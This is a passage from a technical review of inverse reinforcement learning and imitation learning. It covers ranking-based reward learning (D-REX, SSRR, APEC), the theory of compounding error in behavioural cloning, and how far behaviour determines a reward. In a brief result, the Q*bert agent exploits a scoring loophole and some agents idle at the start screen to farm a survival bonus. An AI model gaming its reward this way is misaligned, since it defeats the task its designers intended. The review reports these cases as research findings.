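| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 (2,222) | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 (17) | 30 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 (88) | 83 | 62 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 (9.8) | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 (7,434) | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 (4) | 530 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 (501) | 427 | 365 | 624 |

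D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. The most impressive result is on HalfCheetah, where the clone that produced the ranked rollouts scored −116 and the final policy scored 973. On Hopper, GAIL did better than D-REX, whose scores had a large standard deviation, probably because some rollouts ended in an early fall. On Pong, D-REX scored 18 points below the clone it started from and did worse than the constant reward.

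An agent trained with the constant reward also beat the best demonstration on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, so D-REX's success on those games is weaker evidence that it learned the goal. On Q\*bert, the D-REX agent used a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. The results on Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders are more convincing, since survival alone was not enough to beat the demonstrator.

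Although no person compared the trajectories, Brown and colleagues did build in the judgement that inaction is bad. For each Atari game, they added four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them below everything else. Without these recordings, the learned reward often included a small bonus for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen to collect it. Doing nothing is also enough to survive on Enduro and Seaquest, so part of D-REX's advantage over the constant reward on those games may come from the added recordings. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings contain some domain knowledge.

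D-REX's worst rollouts were also better than the demonstrator's worst on every game except Pong. On Seaquest, for example, its lowest score was 800 and the demonstrator's was 320.

### From an order to an amount: SSRR

A ranking by noise records which rollout had more noise, but not how much more. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) argue in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that this discards useful information. Rollouts with 0%, 1% and 100% noise produce the same ranking as rollouts with 0%, 50% and 100%, although a policy with 1% noise should behave almost like the original.

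They show what the ranking loss does with three such rollouts. Widening the gap between two predicted returns lowers the loss for that pair, but each further increase helps less. If the highest and lowest predicted returns are fixed, the total loss is therefore smallest when the middle one lies exactly halfway between them:

R_middle = (R_high + R_low) / 2

In the two-room example, a robot that crosses and stays has an expected return of 9 without noise, 8.96 with 1% noise, 6.75 with 50% and 4.5 with 100%. The midpoint between the returns at 0% and 100% noise is 6.75, which is correct for the 50% rollout but 2.2 too low for the 1% rollout.

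The argument assumes that the network can set each rollout's return independently. A network that can only assign one value to each room cannot do this. The rollout with 1% noise spends almost as much time in room B as the clean one, so its predicted return must be almost as high. The distortion is therefore a danger mainly for flexible networks, which can fit each trajectory separately.

Chen and colleagues' alternative, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates how much performance drops at each noise level and trains the reward to reproduce that drop. It starts with AIRL, the adversarial method that builds a reward into its discriminator, and gets from it a rough reward and an initial policy. It then injects noise into the policy, scores the rollouts with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

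σ(ε) = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀

The four parameters set the curve's height, steepness, horizontal position and vertical position. Finally, SSRR uses squared error to train a new reward network so that each rollout's total reward is close to σ(ε). It then trains a policy on this reward. The curve smooths out irregularities in the rough reward, but a systematic error in that reward, such as a preference for the wrong kind of movement, can carry over into the curve.

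To justify the S shape, Chen and colleagues trained agents on five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks with different reinforcement learning algorithms and measured their true scores under noise. The curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% for the relationship they attribute to D-REX. This comparison favours the curve because the Atari tests used only five noise levels, and a curve with four adjustable parameters will fit almost any five points that fall steadily. The agents were also fully trained, while SSRR is meant for policies learned from poor demonstrations.

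AIRL's reward has a further weakness for this purpose: it is reliable only near the behaviour of the policy it trained with. Chen and colleagues therefore inject noise during AIRL training as well, a variant they call Noisy-AIRL, so that the discriminator sees a wider range of behaviour. The next table separates the effect of this better data from the effect of the curve. It gives the correlation between learned and true rewards on three tasks, averaged over five datasets:

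| Task | D-REX, cloned policy | SSRR, cloned policy | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

The two methods performed about equally well with rollouts from a cloned policy, and both failed on Hopper. Replacing the cloned policy with Noisy-AIRL raised D-REX's correlation on Hopper from −0.02 to 0.88, so most of the improvement there came from the data. The curve made a large difference only on Ant, and only with the Noisy-AIRL data. The objection to ranking is sound in theory, but these results strongly support it on only one of the three tasks.

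Brown and colleagues found fairly strong correlations for D-REX on most tasks, but Chen and colleagues, who saw it fail on Hopper, had switched off the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls. With the rule on, a Hopper's true return depends almost entirely on how long it stays up, so even a constant positive reward correlates nearly perfectly with that return.

The policies trained with SSRR scored 2,853 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant. Those trained with D-REX scored 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185, and the best demonstrations scored between 1,085 and 1,253. For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, a choice that can't be made without knowing the true reward.

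They also taught a real robot arm to play a topspin stroke in table tennis, starting from five mediocre strokes that they demonstrated by guiding the arm. The robot succeeded on 75% of its attempts, compared with 20% for a policy trained with AIRL. Its successful strokes returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations. The ball's downward acceleration, their measure of spin, was 14% higher, although they describe the gain as 40% more topspin.

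### Other ways to make a policy worse

Random actions do little harm while a robot is idle but a lot during a difficult manoeuvre, so two rollouts with the same noise level can differ greatly in quality. Some behaviour is also worse than random, and noise will rarely produce examples of it. A HalfCheetah that runs backwards, for instance, scores lower than one that acts at random and stays roughly where it is.

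For these reasons, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, tried three more systematic handicaps: training separate AIRL policies with fewer demonstrations, with fewer network layers, or with a stronger penalty on the network's weights. Their method, S3RR, is otherwise the same as SSRR, but it takes more computation because each level of handicap needs its own AIRL run.

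| Handicap | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah score | Ant correlation | Ant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Fewer layers | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Stronger weight penalty | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| Noise (SSRR with Noisy-AIRL) | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

On HalfCheetah, the weight penalty scored 2.8 times as high as SSRR and more than six times as high as the best demonstration. The comparison with SSRR is not exact, because SSRR's results come from the 2020 paper and used different demonstrations. On Ant, all three handicaps led to policies that scored about 950, which is worse than the average demonstration and close to what an Ant earns by standing still for a full episode.

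Part of the explanation may be that stronger handicaps did not always make behaviour worse. With the weight penalty, a policy trained at a strength of 10 behaved randomly, while those trained at 1 and 100 both performed well. The method nevertheless labelled the policy trained at 100 as the worst. Chen and colleagues conclude that probably no single handicap suits every task. Choosing one is difficult, because checking whether a handicap makes behaviour worse requires the score that the method is supposed to do without.

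The table also shows that a high correlation does not guarantee a good policy. With fewer demonstrations, the HalfCheetah reward had almost the same correlation as SSRR's, 0.936 against 0.941, but the resulting policy scored only a fifth as much. The correlation measures how well a reward scores existing trajectories, but a policy trained on that reward may reach different states that the reward overvalues.

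### Later in training

An agent's attempts tend to improve as it learns, so the order in which it made them can serve as a ranking. Brown and colleagues tested this with T-REX on the same robot trajectories they had ranked by true return. On HalfCheetah, using the time order made little difference. The learned policies travelled 51, 55 and 155 units with the three sets of trajectories, compared with 47, 62 and 143 for the true ranking. On Hopper, the distances were 10.7, 11.4 and 11.2 with the time order, compared with 15.1, 10.1 and 15.8 for the true ranking. All six policies learned from the time order went further than the best trajectory in their training set.

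On Ant, the policy trained on the larger set covered 1.3 units, while the best trajectory in that set covered 54.6. The true ranking had also failed there, so the order of the trajectories was not the only problem. Brown and colleagues report that the time-ordered version beat cloning and GAIL in every other case. Their figures contain one more exception, with the largest Hopper set, where GAIL travelled 12.6 units and the time-ordered version travelled 11.2.

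An agent's later attempts are not better if it has stopped improving or if training has become unstable. The agent in this experiment was also learning from the true reward, so the order of its attempts depended on that reward. *Improving Reward Model Generalization from Adversarial Process Enhanced Preferences* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this dependence by recording an agent that learns by adversarial imitation, which needs only demonstrations. The agent's policies tend to approach the demonstrator's as training goes on. The method, APEC, pairs an early policy with a much later one, ranks the later one higher, and trains a reward on many such pairs.

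The wide spacing matters because adversarial training can make a policy worse, as it did for Diwan and colleagues' walking policy. Zhang and colleagues show theoretically that the later policy in each pair they select is better than the earlier one.

APEC and SSRR both begin with adversarial imitation, but SSRR keeps only the final policy and adds noise to it. D-REX adds noise to a cloned policy. Zhang and colleagues argue that noise around a single policy covers too narrow a range of behaviour, while the policies from a whole training run differ more. The results for Noisy-AIRL also suggest that the choice of rollouts can matter more than the loss. Zhang and colleagues tested APEC on eight control tasks, some with camera images as input. They report that its preferences covered more behaviour than those of the methods they compared it with, and that its rewards were closer to the true ones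 and led to better policies. The best behaviour in APEC's ranking is still only about as good as the demonstrator's, so APEC, like D-REX, relies on extrapolation to do better.

### Later in the same demonstration

If a robot reaches for a cup and succeeds, its position near the end of the recording is usually closer to the goal than its position near the start. The recording then contains its own ranking of states. Naranjo-Campos, Victores and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Expert-Based Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this order in a method called TEXB-IRL. For two states s_i and s_j from one demonstration, where s_j comes later, the loss is

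ln(1 + exp(α(t_j − t_i) − (r(s_j) − r(s_i))))

where t runs from 0 at the start of the demonstration to 1 at the end. The loss falls as the later state's reward rises above the earlier one's. If α were zero, this would be exactly T-REX's loss for two snippets of one state each. The term with α asks for a larger difference in reward between states that are further apart in time, but at the value they use, 0.05, it has little effect.

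A second loss trains the reward function to assign higher reward to the demonstrator's states than to those the current policy visits, so the policy and the reward function train together, as in adversarial imitation.

Naranjo-Campos and colleagues compare only states from the same demonstration, since one person may be further along after ten seconds than another is after twenty. Even within one demonstration, later states are not always better. A demonstrator may have to move away from the goal to get round an obstacle, and if the attempt fails, the last states may be the worst. TEXB-IRL assumes that the demonstrations are successful, though nobody has to label them as such.

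Ordering states by time also doesn't suit tasks without an end point. When a HalfCheetah is running steadily, its posture at step 900 is no better than at step 100. Similarly, a robot that keeps crossing between two rooms goes from the first to the second as often as it goes back, so the order of its visits doesn't show which room is better. Most of the evidence for D-REX and SSRR comes from robot locomotion and games, so ordering states by time is more an option for a different kind of task than a replacement for these methods.

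The evidence for TEXB-IRL is preliminary. Naranjo-Campos and colleagues tested it on balancing a pendulum and on reaching for a target with a simulated arm. On both tasks its final performance was about the same as GAIL's, but GAIL learned faster. On the reaching task it finished ahead of TW-CIRL, which also rewards later steps more but needs to know which episodes succeeded. The reaching demonstrations came from a controller that moves the hand towards the target, so later states were closer to the goal almost by design. A more distinctive result is the map of its learned reward for the pendulum, which was highest near the upright position and looked more like the true reward than the other three methods' maps did.

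## Copying actions without learning a reward

Behavioural cloning needs only recorded demonstrations. It doesn't require a simulator or practice on a real robot, which a poorly trained policy could damage. It also avoids the instability that comes from training a policy against a discriminator, as adversarial imitation does.

Cloning is also often good enough. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) gave each method 25 demonstrations of simulated locomotion tasks. Cloning matches the demonstrator with that much data, so they made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the policy's action with a random one. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) did the same with 64 demonstrations. Both papers proposed alternatives to cloning, and the standard tasks left those alternatives little room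 to do better.

### Errors that grow with the square of the horizon

The usual objection to cloning is compounding error. Let H be the horizon, the number of steps in an episode, and suppose each step is worth at most one point. In the states the demonstrator visits, the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε. At worst, its first mistake costs all the points that remain, so the expected loss is at most

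ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εH²/2

With 1,000 steps and ε = 0.0001, the clone makes a mistake in about one episode in ten, and the bound is 50 points. Doubling the length of the episode quadruples the bound. Ross and Bagnell published a bound of this kind in 2010. They showed that it is tight even for environments with three states, according to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024).

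The worst case occurs when a mistake can't be undone, such as a fall from a cliff. If each mistake lost only one point, the expected loss in the example would be 0.1 points instead of 50. A clone may fail to recover even where recovery is easy, because the recordings don't show how. In 2011, Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, in which the demonstrator supplies the right action for the states the learner visits. Its loss grows as εkH, where k is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. When a mistake can't be undone, k can be as large as H, and DAgger has no advantage. It also needs a demonstrator who is available throughout training.

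### When the horizon does not matter

Foster and colleagues found that the classical argument combines two worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose a policy is wrong in 0.1% of steps, and episodes last 1,000 steps. If it makes one mistake in every episode, it contradicts every demonstration, so training can rule it out immediately. If all its mistakes fall in one episode in 1,000, hundreds of demonstrations may fail to expose it, but it also does damage only that rarely.

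Their proof therefore counts episodes instead of steps. Let ρ be the share of episodes in which the clone and the demonstrator disagree at least once. This share is the same whichever of them is in control, because both pass through the same states until they first disagree. An episode with a disagreement costs at most R, the range of possible returns, so the expected loss is at most Rρ. Cloning with log loss, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, keeps ρ small. With probability at least 1 − δ,

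demonstrator's return − clone's return ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The horizon doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, 1,400 demonstrations keep the loss below 10% of R, whether episodes last 50 steps or 500. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the loss grows linearly, not quadratically.

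The result requires that the demonstrator always take the same action in the same state, that one of the candidate policies match the demonstrator exactly, and that the policy share its parameters across steps, as a single neural network does. With a separate policy for each step, ln |Π| grows with H and the quadratic dependence returns. If the demonstrator acts randomly and every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as H². No method can avoid this in general, even by querying the demonstrator.

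Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by varying the episode length from 50 to 500 steps, rescaling rewards to keep the expert's average return the same. The clone's loss hardly changed on Walker2d and fell slightly on the Atari game Beam Rider. It grew with length on a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences needing a more complex policy. The clone used the same network architecture as the expert in these tests, so an exact match was always possible, which is not guaranteed when the demonstrator is human. Foster and colleagues also expect cloning to be unstable in some practical settings, and consider the theory's assumptions too coarse to explain when.

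### An offline method that reduces to cloning

*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) introduced ValueDICE, which seemed to show that a method could outperform cloning without practice in the environment. Like adversarial imitation, ValueDICE trains a policy to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure, but its objective can be computed from recordings alone. With one demonstration, it beat cloning on several MuJoCo tasks.

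In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) traced this advantage to regularisation. Cloning did well early in training, then got worse as it overfitted the single trajectory. With a small penalty on the network's weights, cloning nearly matched the expert, as ValueDICE did. ValueDICE already included a regulariser and did poorly without it.

The similarity also has a theoretical explanation. Without practice, ValueDICE's objective involves only the recorded states, so it doesn't constrain the policy in other states. Li and colleagues proved that cloning's solution is also optimal for ValueDICE when the discount factor is zero and there are finitely many states and actions. For a related method that uses a different distance between occupancy measures, they proved that cloning's solution is the only optimum, given one demonstration and episodes of fixed length. They didn't prove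 the equivalence for ValueDICE with an ordinary discount factor, though their experiments support it.

One trajectory can be enough because the MuJoCo tasks are almost deterministic and start from nearly the same state each time. A policy that reproduces every recorded action stays on the recorded path. Thinning the demonstrations, as Ho and Ermon did, hurts cloning because it removes most of that path. When Li and colleagues thinned theirs, ValueDICE failed even when it could practice in the environment, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic still worked.

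### Two systems that look the same

The guarantee of Foster and colleagues depends on the clone matching the demonstrator's actions exactly. When the action is a torque or a steering angle, a clone almost never does so, and nearly every episode contains a disagreement, which makes the guarantee useless. The clone's performance then depends on whether small errors stay small.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that they may not, even in environments that look safe. They assume that the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the demonstrator is in control. The demonstrator's policy is deterministic and smooth. The learner sees only demonstrations and must return a policy that is also smooth, and either deterministic or with the same random noise in every state. In the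 worst case, its error in operation is at least of the order of

1.05^H × (smallest achievable error in the demonstrator's states)

up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy must be. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations can't tell apart. In one version, the state consists of two numbers, p and q, and the action consists of u and v:

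System 1: next p = 1.5p + 0.75q + u; next q = −0.75p + v

System 2: next p = −0.875p + 0.75q + u; next q = v

In the recordings near the resting point, p is always 0. The demonstrator chooses u = −0.75q and v = 0, which brings both numbers to 0 in either system, so the recordings are identical.

Now suppose a small error elsewhere leaves the learner with p = 0.001. A smooth policy that copies the demonstrator is roughly u = −0.75q + ap, where the recordings don't determine a. Each step multiplies p by 1.5 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.875 in system 2. For p to shrink, a must lie between −2.5 and −0.5 in system 1 and between −0.125 and 1.875 in system 2, so no value of a works for both. Even the best compromise, a = −0.3125, increases the size of p by 19% per step, so the error grows from 0.001 to almost 1 in 40 steps.

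If the learner did nothing, the error would eventually fade in both systems. In system 1, it would fade because p changes q, which then pushes p back. Copying u = −0.75q cancels that push, so imitation itself makes the system unstable. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system built on this principle, the clone's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training, but its error when controlling the system rose. Over long runs, random actions did better than any of the learned policies.

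If the environment may be unstable when nobody acts and the state has enough dimensions, no learner that has only demonstrations can avoid exponential error, whatever kind of policy it uses.

These are worst cases, and many tasks with continuous actions are easier. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, Foster and colleagues saw no growth in the clone's loss over 500 steps.

### Why a reward would not help

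The exponential bound applies to any training method that uses only the demonstrations, including inverse reinforcement learning that never interacts with the environment. The proof uses the same cost function for both systems, so even a learner that knew the true reward couldn't tell which system it was in and would still be subject to the bound.

The learner lacks information about the dynamics. In system 1, setting a to −1.5 would remove the error in one step, while in system 2 the right value is 0.875. A little practice with p away from 0 would reveal which system it was in. When an interactive method beats cloning on such a problem, the improvement comes from the interaction, not from the reward as such.

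### Ways out without practice

Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways to avoid exponential error without interaction, provided the environment is stable when no actions are taken. One is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time without checking the state in between. This gives the environment's stability time to shrink an error before the policy reacts to it. In their simulations, chunks of four or eight actions worked better than choosing one action at a time.

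Another is to let the randomness depend on the state, as a diffusion policy can. Suppose a single number x changes by

next x = ±2x + u

where the sign is fixed but unknown. A smooth deterministic policy can't shrink x under both signs. But a policy that chooses u = 2x or u = −2x with equal probability has a 50% chance at each step of landing exactly on 0, where it then stays. The chance that it is still off target after ten steps is about one in 1,000, though by then the error would be enormous. In the simulations, diffusion policies accumulated less error than ordinary cloning. Engineers usually choose them because they can represent several different strategies, but this demonstrator had only one. Simchowitz and colleagues consider the evidence for these more complex policies preliminary.

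The third way is to collect better data. If the demonstrator's states are spread out in every direction, for example by small random disturbances, the recordings show how to correct an error in p. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the error of ordinary cloning then grows only polynomially with the horizon, even if the environment is unstable when nobody acts, as long as the demonstrator keeps it stable.

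### What interaction buys

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, compare imitation methods by the averages, or moments, that they match, such as Abbeel and Ng's feature counts. The methods differ in whether they compare rewards or action values, and in whose states they make the comparison:

| What the learner matches | Examples | Needed besides demonstrations | Worst-case loss |
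|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards along whole rollouts | GAIL, maximum-entropy IRL | Practice | εH |
| Action values in the demonstrator's states | Cloning, ValueDICE | Nothing | εH² |
| Action values in the learner's states | DAgger | Practice and a demonstrator to query | εkH |

Here ε is the remaining error in whatever the method matches, so two methods with the same ε can produce very different policies. Suppose a learner steps off a cliff at the start of 1% of episodes and loses all 1,000 points in each, for an average loss of 10. For cloning, ε is 0.00001, because only one action in 100,000 steps is wrong, and εH² is 10. A comparison of rollouts also counts all the time spent at the bottom, so its ε is 0.01, and εH is again 10. Interaction makes the measured error 1,000 times larger in training, but the average loss is the same. Swamy and colleagues note that when mistakes are irreversible,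 even an interactive learner has to make them less and less often as episodes get longer.

### Making practice cheaper

Learning by interaction can take many attempts. Suppose an episode consists of 20 choices between two actions, and each sequence of choices leads somewhere different. A learner that is rewarded only at the end of one of the 1,048,576 possible paths may have to try most of them. Cloning requires learning only the 20 separate choices along the demonstrator's path.

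In their 2023 paper, Swamy and colleagues reduce the search by starting the learner in states taken from the demonstrations. The learner tries an action there and follows its current policy to the end of the episode. The practice needed in each round then grows polynomially with the horizon instead of exponentially. However, the learner sees too few of the states that its own early mistakes lead to, so in the worst case its error again grows quadratically with the horizon. Their practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes these starts with ordinary ones. It found good policies faster than a strong adversarial baseline on four of five tasks. An even mix worked best for locomotion, while starting only from demonstrated states worked better in mazes. The method requires resetting the learner to chosen states, which is usually possible in simulators but rarely on real robots.

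Ren and colleagues remove the need for resets with hybrid inverse reinforcement learning. They prove that the learner only has to do as well as the demonstrator on average over the rewards it faces, rather than find the best policy for each one, as long as those rewards keep exposing differences between the two. Their method HyPE therefore trains the learner's value estimates on a mixture of its own experience and the demonstrations, which supply examples of good behaviour that it would otherwise have to discover. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that adding demonstrations to the learner's stored experience in this way let it reach 90% of the demonstrator's performance sooner on all four MuJoCo tasks tested. Ren and colleagues' second method, HyPER, also learns a model of the environment and resets the learner to demonstrated states inside that model.

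Both methods needed less practice than earlier ones on locomotion tasks with random disturbances. With a simulated four-legged robot in a large maze, the earlier interactive methods, including FILTER, scored zero. HyPE did better but still lost to cloning, while HyPER beat cloning, without resets in the real environment. Interaction therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage if the learner can't reach useful experience.

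### Separating the reward from the interaction

Comparing cloning with GAIL does not isolate the effect of a learned reward, because GAIL also practises in the environment. Swamy and colleagues' 2021 experiments come closer by comparing two methods that both practise: their own AdRIL, whose reward changes as the learner improves, and the earlier SQIL, whose reward is fixed in advance. SQIL's performance collapsed during training and AdRIL's did not, so the adaptive reward was better than the fixed one, at least as a training signal. The experiments did not test practice without any reward.

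A fuller experiment would give four learners the same complete demonstrations and the same policy network:

| | No reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Cloning | Inverse reinforcement learning, then offline reinforcement learning on the same recordings |
| Demonstrations and practice | Cloning, limited to policies that are stable in a model of the environment learned from practice | Hybrid inverse reinforcement learning |

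The two learners that practise would get the same number of steps. The tasks should have continuous actions, varied starting states and random disturbances, because the standard tasks leave cloning little room to improve. Episodes should have a fixed length, so that a reward can't help merely by being positive.

If interaction is what matters, both learners in the bottom row should beat both in the top row, with little difference between the columns. If the reward itself helps, the right-hand learner in each row should beat the left-hand one. Simchowitz and colleagues' proof implies that, for their pair of systems, a reward can't prevent compounding error in a top-row learner whose policy is smooth and simple. They also point out that a learner which knows the dynamics can avoid compounding error without a reward by considering only stable policies. Testing the bottom-left learner would show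 whether this still works when the learner has to learn the dynamics from practice.

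## How far behaviour determines the reward

A reward can fit the recorded behaviour without being the one the demonstrator was pursuing. More recordings reduce this ambiguity, but even unlimited recordings would not eliminate it.

To see why, suppose the robot in the two-room example moves by pressing one of two buttons. From either room, the left button always takes it to room B and the right button always takes it to room A. As before, each step in B earns one point and γ is 0.9. The demonstrator starts in A and presses left at every step.

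### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that watching an optimal agent can never rule this reward out. They also prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. The result covers tasks that never end. If episodes can end early, an added constant acts as a bonus or penalty for surviving, which can change the optimal policies.

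Potential shaping changes the reward more drastically. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with zero for any state that ends the episode, and let

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Along a trajectory, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The robot gains γΦ(s₁) when it enters s₁ and loses the same amount, after discounting, when it leaves. The same cancellation happens at every later state, so only the potential of the starting state is left. Shaping therefore changes the return of every trajectory from that state by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same.

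### The swapped exits

Let Φ be 1 in room B and 0 in room A. The shaped reward is 0.9 for every step that ends in B and 0 for every step that ends in A. In these rooms, a step ends in B exactly when the robot presses left, so the shaped reward is the same as a reward of 0.9 for pressing left. Starting from A, always pressing left returns 9 under both this reward and the true one, and alternating between left and right returns 4.74 under both. Every trajectory from A has the same return under the two rewards, so rankings can't distinguish them either, and neither could exact returns.

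If left instead leads to A and right leads to B, an agent rewarded for being in B presses right and still gets a return of 9. An agent rewarded for pressing left keeps pressing left, so it stays in A and gets a true return of 0.

This failure comes from rewarding "pressing left" instead of "arriving in B", which changes the reward only for steps that were impossible before the swap. Shaping is not the cause, because a reward of 0.9 for arriving in B is also shaped and still leads the agent to B after the swap.

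Shaping can make a bad policy optimal if the discount factor changes, because the shaping terms cancel only for the γ in the formula. With Φ(B) = 20 and γ = 0.9 in the formula, the shaped reward is +18 for going from A to B, −1 for staying in B, −19 for going back, and 0 for staying in A. If the agent also plans with γ = 0.9, the best policy from A is still to go to B and stay there, which returns 9. If it plans with γ = 0.99, the same policy returns 18 − 99 = −81, and the best policy is to stay in A.

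### What unlimited data would settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which changes to the reward leave each kind of data unchanged. These changes are harmless for a later use of the reward if they also leave the result of that use unchanged.

Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state, which allows one further change. If an action has several possible outcomes, we can raise the reward for one and lower it for another, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Outcomes that never occur can have any reward. They call this S′-redistribution, or redistribution for short.

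Demonstrations from an optimal agent reveal the least about the reward. Skalse and colleagues assume that the agent takes each optimal action at least some of the time. This rules out the all-zero reward, which makes every action optimal, unless the agent takes every available action. But any reward that makes exactly the same actions optimal fits the demonstrations equally well, so they can't show whether an action the agent never takes is slightly worse or disastrous.

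A maximum-entropy demonstrator reveals more, because the frequency of each mistake shows how costly it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the rewards behind such a policy π are exactly those of the form

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives one reward, and v is then the soft value function for that reward. With two rooms and two buttons, the reward consists of four numbers. The policy supplies only two, the probability of pressing left in each room, so two remain free. One is an overall constant. The other is how much of the preference for left comes from the button and how much from room B.

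The formula also assumes that we know how random the demonstrator is. If we don't, behaviour doesn't determine the scale of the reward either, since doubling both the rewards and the randomness gives the same policy. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Magnac and Thesmar established essentially the same ambiguity in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

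Noise in comparisons of trajectories helps to determine the reward. If a judge errs according to the exponential formula that T-REX uses and prefers one trajectory to another 73% of the time, the preferred trajectory's return is higher by 1. A judge who never errs reveals only which return is higher. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10. Values of 0, 9 and 10 would give the same order but lead to a different choice between the middle outcome and an even gamble between the best and the worst. The gamble is worth 5 on average, which is more than 1 but less than 9. Brown and colleagues' rankings by true return are noiseless. Noise has this advantage only if judgements can be repeated without limit and the errors follow the formula exactly.

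The middle column of the table gives Skalse and colleagues' results. A fragment is a piece of a trajectory of any length, starting anywhere.

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that remain open | Later uses they can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories of an optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states visited; almost any change elsewhere | Ranking imperfect policies; predicting mistakes; new dynamics, discount factor or starting states |
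| Trajectories of a maximum-entropy demonstrator | Shaping; redistribution; rewards of unreachable steps | Comparing returns from different starting states; new dynamics or discount factor |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible steps | New dynamics that make those steps possible |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards of unreachable steps | New dynamics, discount factor or starting states |
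| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Rescaling; in some environments, any change that keeps the rewards in order and zero at zero; rewards of impossible steps | Choosing between gambles, even in the same environment; new dynamics |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least rescaling and everything that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave open | Choosing between gambles, even in the same environment; new dynamics, discount factor or starting states |

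Noisy comparisons of fragments determine so much about the reward because they include comparisons of a single step with no step, which give that step's reward directly. No real dataset comes close to containing all these comparisons.

Every row involves new dynamics. For data that consist of a policy's behaviour, Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any average value. This result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If we assume, as AIRL does, that the reward depends only on the current room, the reward for pressing left is no longer a candidate.

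### More environments and more discount factors

Watching the same demonstrator in a changed environment can also help distinguish between candidate reward functions. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x on a grid. Some of those paths pass through another square, y, which may carry a smaller reward than x or none. If an experimenter moves the walls and the agent now prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, then y must carry a reward, and its size relative to x's is easier to estimate.

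An experimenter who can design any dynamics can find the reward of each of d states to within a fraction ε of the full range, apart from scale and a constant, using a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε). The method assumes an optimal agent and a reward that depends only on the state. Each environment in the first series pairs up the remaining candidates for the best state and lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other, which halves the number of candidates. A second series finds the worst state. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, and those odds give the state's reward. For 100 states and an accuracy of 1%, this takes about 21 environments.

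Few experimenters have such freedom. Amin and Singh ran a test with mazes of 10 by 10 squares in which the experimenter could change only the walls. The largest reward was 10, and the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

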